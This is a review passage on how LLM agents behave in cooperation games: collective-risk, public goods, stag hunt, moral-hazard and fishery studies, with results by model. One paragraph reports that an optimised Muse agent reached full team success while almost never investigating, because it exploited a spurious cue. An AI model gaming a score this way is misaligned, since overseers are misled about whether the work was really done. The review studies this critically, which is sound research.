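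An equal share of the target is 20 units, or 2 per round. If every agent contributes this share, each keeps 20 for certain, while if none contributes, each keeps 40(1 − p) on average. The group therefore gains by reaching the target only if p is above 1/2. Even then, an agent shouldn't contribute if nobody else does, because it can't reach the target of 120 alone.

Each model played 110 games against copies of itself, ten at each of 11 risk levels from 0 to 1. The best possible average payoff was 25.5.

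| Model | Units paid per agent at zero risk | Games that reached the target | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 98% | 18.9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 100% | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 70% | 19.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 2% | 10.9 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 100% | 5.0 |

Luna's 70% includes the ten games without risk, in which it sensibly paid nothing. Every model except Grok paid almost the same amount at every risk level above zero. Human groups in an earlier experiment with the same rules reached the target in half their games when the risk was 90% and in none when it was 10%. Strong risk aversion could explain why the models paid when the risk was low, but not why four of them paid when there was no risk.

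A high success rate could hide poor play. Grok's groups always reached the target but kept contributing afterwards. Qwen's groups nearly always failed because most of their agents contributed nothing in the last round. All of these groups would have succeeded if each agent had repeated its previous move.

### How far agents adjusted to one another

Huynh and colleagues tested whether the models adjusted to their partners by placing each one with five scripted players. If the partners always pay 0, the model cannot reach the target alone, and if they always pay 4, they reach it without the model's help. In both cases the best reply is to pay nothing, but no model consistently did so. Only 186 of the 1,000 games with scripted partners were played optimally, and in all 186 the best reply was the equal share.

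The models did respond to their partners, though. For every model except Grok, the type of partner explained 69% to 92% of the variation in payments, and the level of risk explained at most 5%. Once the outcome was settled, Claude and Gemini almost stopped paying, while Qwen and Grok paid another 8 to 16 units on average.

Most models also paid less when more of their partners were copies of Grok, which overpaid. This is the pattern expected in the game of Chicken. Luna, for example, paid only 10.5 units when it had five such partners.

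When every agent pays exactly an equal share, the group misses its target if any one of them underpays in the last round. Groups of six Gemini agents never missed the target, but groups of five Gemini agents and one Qwen agent reached it in only 11 of 30 games. Agents that had paid a little extra could make up for one agent's shortfall.

Copying successful agents could make this worse, as in the orchard. In a simulated population of six, where agents copied those with higher payoffs, Qwen spread most because it contributed less than the others in its group. At 90% risk, models selected this way reached the target in 47% of games, compared with 76% for models chosen at random. In populations of eight or more, copying favoured Gemini at moderate and high risk.

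### What agents learn from watching one another

Ilami and Heydari (2026), in *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, had ten copies of a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, play a threshold public goods game. In each of 20 rounds, every agent could give up to 20 tokens. Once the group had given 800 tokens, each agent received 40 tokens in every remaining round. If all ten gave the maximum, they would reach this threshold in four rounds. The agents weren't told the threshold at the start, but after each round they learned how far short they were.

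The researchers varied the number of links that let one agent see another's past contributions. With no links, the group's score, which counts early rewards more, averaged 3,628. It fell to 3,057 with 40 links, recovered to 3,572 with 70, and fell to 2,793 when every agent could see all the others. Under the game's payoffs, a group that never contributed would score about 2,570, and one that contributed everything until it reached the threshold would score well over 5,000. The scores depend on whether and when a group reached the threshold and on what it gave up, so they aren't success rates.

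The effect was larger in an ordinary public goods game. Agents contributed about 66% of their tokens with no links between them and 29% with every possible link, as calculated from the scores with slightly more weight on early rounds. Observation spread free-riding because agents imitated one another's low contributions. Imitation also explains why groups did worst when their links formed two tight clusters joined by a bridge. The clusters let low contributions become entrenched, although in many evolutionary models clusters protect cooperators.

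The same model did well in a stag hunt that needed all ten agents. It scored 2,082 without links and 2,408 with all of them. The maximum was about 2,570, and hunting only hare would have scored 1,540. These agents didn't have to find the joint action by chance, because they could read in the prompt that it was worthwhile.

### Reasoning models and free-riding

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found that reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem before answering, free-rode more than ordinary ones. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds of a public goods game. Each had 20 tokens per round, and the game multiplied contributions by 1.6 and divided them equally. Agents also chose each round whether to join a group whose members could reward or punish one another. Rewarding took 1 token from the giver and added 1 to the recipient, while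 punishing took 1 token from the punisher and 3 from the target.

| Model | Reasoning model | Average contribution | Contributions of 5 or less | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | no | 18.7 | 0% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o | no | 13.7 | 0% | 0.00 |
| o1-mini | yes | 5.4 | 69% | 0.60 |
| o1-preview | yes | 9.2 | 51% | 0.08 |
| o3-mini, low effort | yes | 9.3 | 7% | 0.22 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | yes | 11.1 | 0% | 0.71 |
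| o3-mini, high effort | yes | 12.6 | 30% | 0.88 |

The difference between the two groups is large, but more reasoning doesn't always mean smaller contributions. When o3-mini agents reasoned for longer, they contributed more on average, although they also split into high contributors and free-riders. The models also differ in many ways besides reasoning, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of reasoning.

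Newer models don't divide as neatly. *M3-BENCH* (Xie, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 of them, including reasoning versions from three developers. In a public goods game, the reasoning versions scored within 2 points out of 100 of the same developers' general models on behaviour, but 6 to 11 points lower on communication. The behaviour score combines several measures, so the models may still have differed in how much they contributed. The results do suggest that being able to talk won't help much if a model doesn't share its reasoning.

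### Paying to help a teammate

*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) also found large differences among newer models. Moral hazard here means that an agent has too little reason to make an effort that mainly benefits others. In the game, each of two agents chooses among several options, one of which is secretly unsafe. Only the agent's partner can find out which, but the partner loses 0.10 in reward by checking and gives up a local reward of 0.35. The partner can then post a warning. Each agent gets 0.15 for choosing the best safe option, and 0.50 more if both do so.

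With these payoffs, both agents do better if both investigate. Teams of GPT-5.6 Sol agents succeeded in 100% of episodes, Claude Opus 4.8 in 78%, Muse Spark 1.1 in 22% and Fable 5 in none. Muse and Fable followed the required answer format less than half the time, so these rates don't measure only willingness to help.

The incentive to free-ride depends on how much is deducted from an agent's payoff for investigating. When the deduction is between 0.15 and 0.30, the pair does better if both investigate, but each agent would do better by letting only its partner investigate, as in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Sol investigated in 99% of cases at a deduction of 0.15, 70% at 0.30 and 4% at 0.40. It kept cooperating at deductions where an agent maximizing only its own payoff would have stopped.

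A second experiment fixed the partner's behaviour and varied the share of the team reward that went to the agent being tested. If that share is α and the price is k, investigating adds α to the agent's payoff and takes away 0.35 + k. A self-interested agent should therefore investigate when

α > 0.35 + k.

Sol's switching points differed from this line by only 0.013 on average, and Opus's by 0.030. But where investigating would help the team and lower the agent's own payoff, Opus investigated in 46% of cases and Fable in 98%. Both had answered every question about the payoffs correctly, so Fable had read the incentives correctly but didn't follow them. In the ordinary game, however, Fable investigated less as the price rose and had stopped completely by 0.40. Results from one version of a game may therefore not predict a model's behaviour in another.

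Malenfant then let an optimiser rewrite the instructions to raise the team's score. Muse's success rose from 22% to 100%, while the share of cases it investigated fell from 51% to 0.3%. It had learned that the option with the highest visible value was always unsafe. Success fell to 12.5% when Malenfant broke this link and to zero when he reversed it. As with lazy agents in joint training, a high team score did not prove that both agents were doing their share of the work.

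### Punishment and shared norms

Prompted models make little use of punishment compared with people. In the human experiment that Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues adapted, players punished 1.66 times for every reward. GPT-4o almost never punished, yet its agents still contributed more than two thirds of their tokens, so their cooperation evidently didn't depend on punishing free-riders.

o3-mini at high effort, the model that punished most relative to how much it rewarded, earned only 37 tokens per agent per round, less than the 40 each agent would have had if nobody had contributed or punished. Rewards only move tokens between agents, so punishment probably caused much of the loss, as it did among Dasgupta and Musolesi's learners.

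The threat of punishment doesn't always raise contributions either. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) had groups of four Qwen2.5 agents play ten rounds of a public goods game. Adding a punishment stage slightly lowered their contributions, whereas it raises contributions among people. This conflicts with Avalon-M1's 94% to 97%, but the models and games differ, and Avalon-M1 had also trained on teamwork.

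Agents enforce cooperation more reliably when a designer tells them to. In *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (Warnakulasuriya, Dissanayake and colleagues, 2025), eight agents split restaurant bills and chose between cheap and expensive meals. The prompt gave each agent a strategy, such as punishing anyone who ordered the expensive meal. Agents given the "moralist" strategy also punished those that failed to punish, which addresses second-order free-riding. Agents could switch to strategies that had done better, and punishment supported cooperation. But the researchers supplied the strategies, so the result doesn't show that agents would take up punishment unprompted.

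In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025) had groups of agents fish from a shared lake without telling them the formula that linked fishing to future stocks. Agents could give up some of their own payoff to punish others, see how their peers were doing, and vote on a rule for the group. Each run ended when the fish ran out, an agent starved, or 50 rounds had passed.

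In tests with three of the models, groups that could neither vote nor learn from their peers lasted 16 rounds on average. Initially selfish groups that could only vote lasted 38 rounds. Learning from successful peers was less reliable, because it could spread overfishing. The benefit of voting fits the results from Allelopathic Harvest, where agents did better once they had a common rule to follow. The tests didn't remove punishment, so they don't show how much it contributed. In a separate simulation, cooperation collapsed after the researchers switched punishment off, but those agents followed fixed rules and weren't language models.

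### What wording and training could explain

In the collective-risk game, the original prompt called a missed target a "disaster" and told the group that it "must" reach the target. Neutral wording changed most models' payments little. When there was no risk, adding a sentence saying that only the agent's own cash mattered cut payments sharply, from 20.9 units to 0.3 for Claude and from 20.0 to 1.4 for Gemini. Much of the apparent generosity at zero risk therefore arose because the original prompt didn't state the agent's goal.

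But stating the goal didn't make most models adjust their contributions to the risk. At 10% risk, Claude and Gemini still contributed about 20 units. Only Luna switched from a low contribution of 7.7 units to a full share when the risk rose to 90%. When asked separately, Claude, Gemini and Luna could mostly say which strategy had the higher average payoff, but under the original prompt they contributed the same amount regardless of which strategy that was. Huynh and colleagues suggest that models calculate when asked a question but fall back on a default, such as splitting the target equally, when asked to act.

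The wording of the prompt may also explain why Ilami and Heydari's agents hunted the stag so readily. The researchers told the agents that everyone earns far more when the group coordinates on stag, which is close to telling them what to choose. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues deliberately gave their agents no goal, so each model had to supply one. The reasoning models may have been more likely to assume that the goal was to maximise their own tokens, as in a textbook problem.

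Training appears to shape these defaults. Teo compared versions of Qwen2.5 before and after instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow requests. The tuned versions contributed more in the first round. At every model size, contributions then stayed level or rose, whereas people's usually decline. The agents also didn't defect in the last round, even when the prompt identified it. They seemed to recognise the type of game and keep to one level of cooperation, responding little to what the others did.

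If recognising a textbook game makes reasoning models free-ride, they should free-ride less when the game is harder to recognise. Gupta and colleagues withheld the payoff formula partly so that models couldn't rely on strategies remembered from training. In their fishing game, when the lake had fast-growing fish, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 outlasted every other model and often reached the 50-round limit, while GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 lasted about 30 rounds. This result fits the explanation, but it comes from one model in one game, and DeepSeek-R1 may have done well because sustaining a fish stock also rewards planning.
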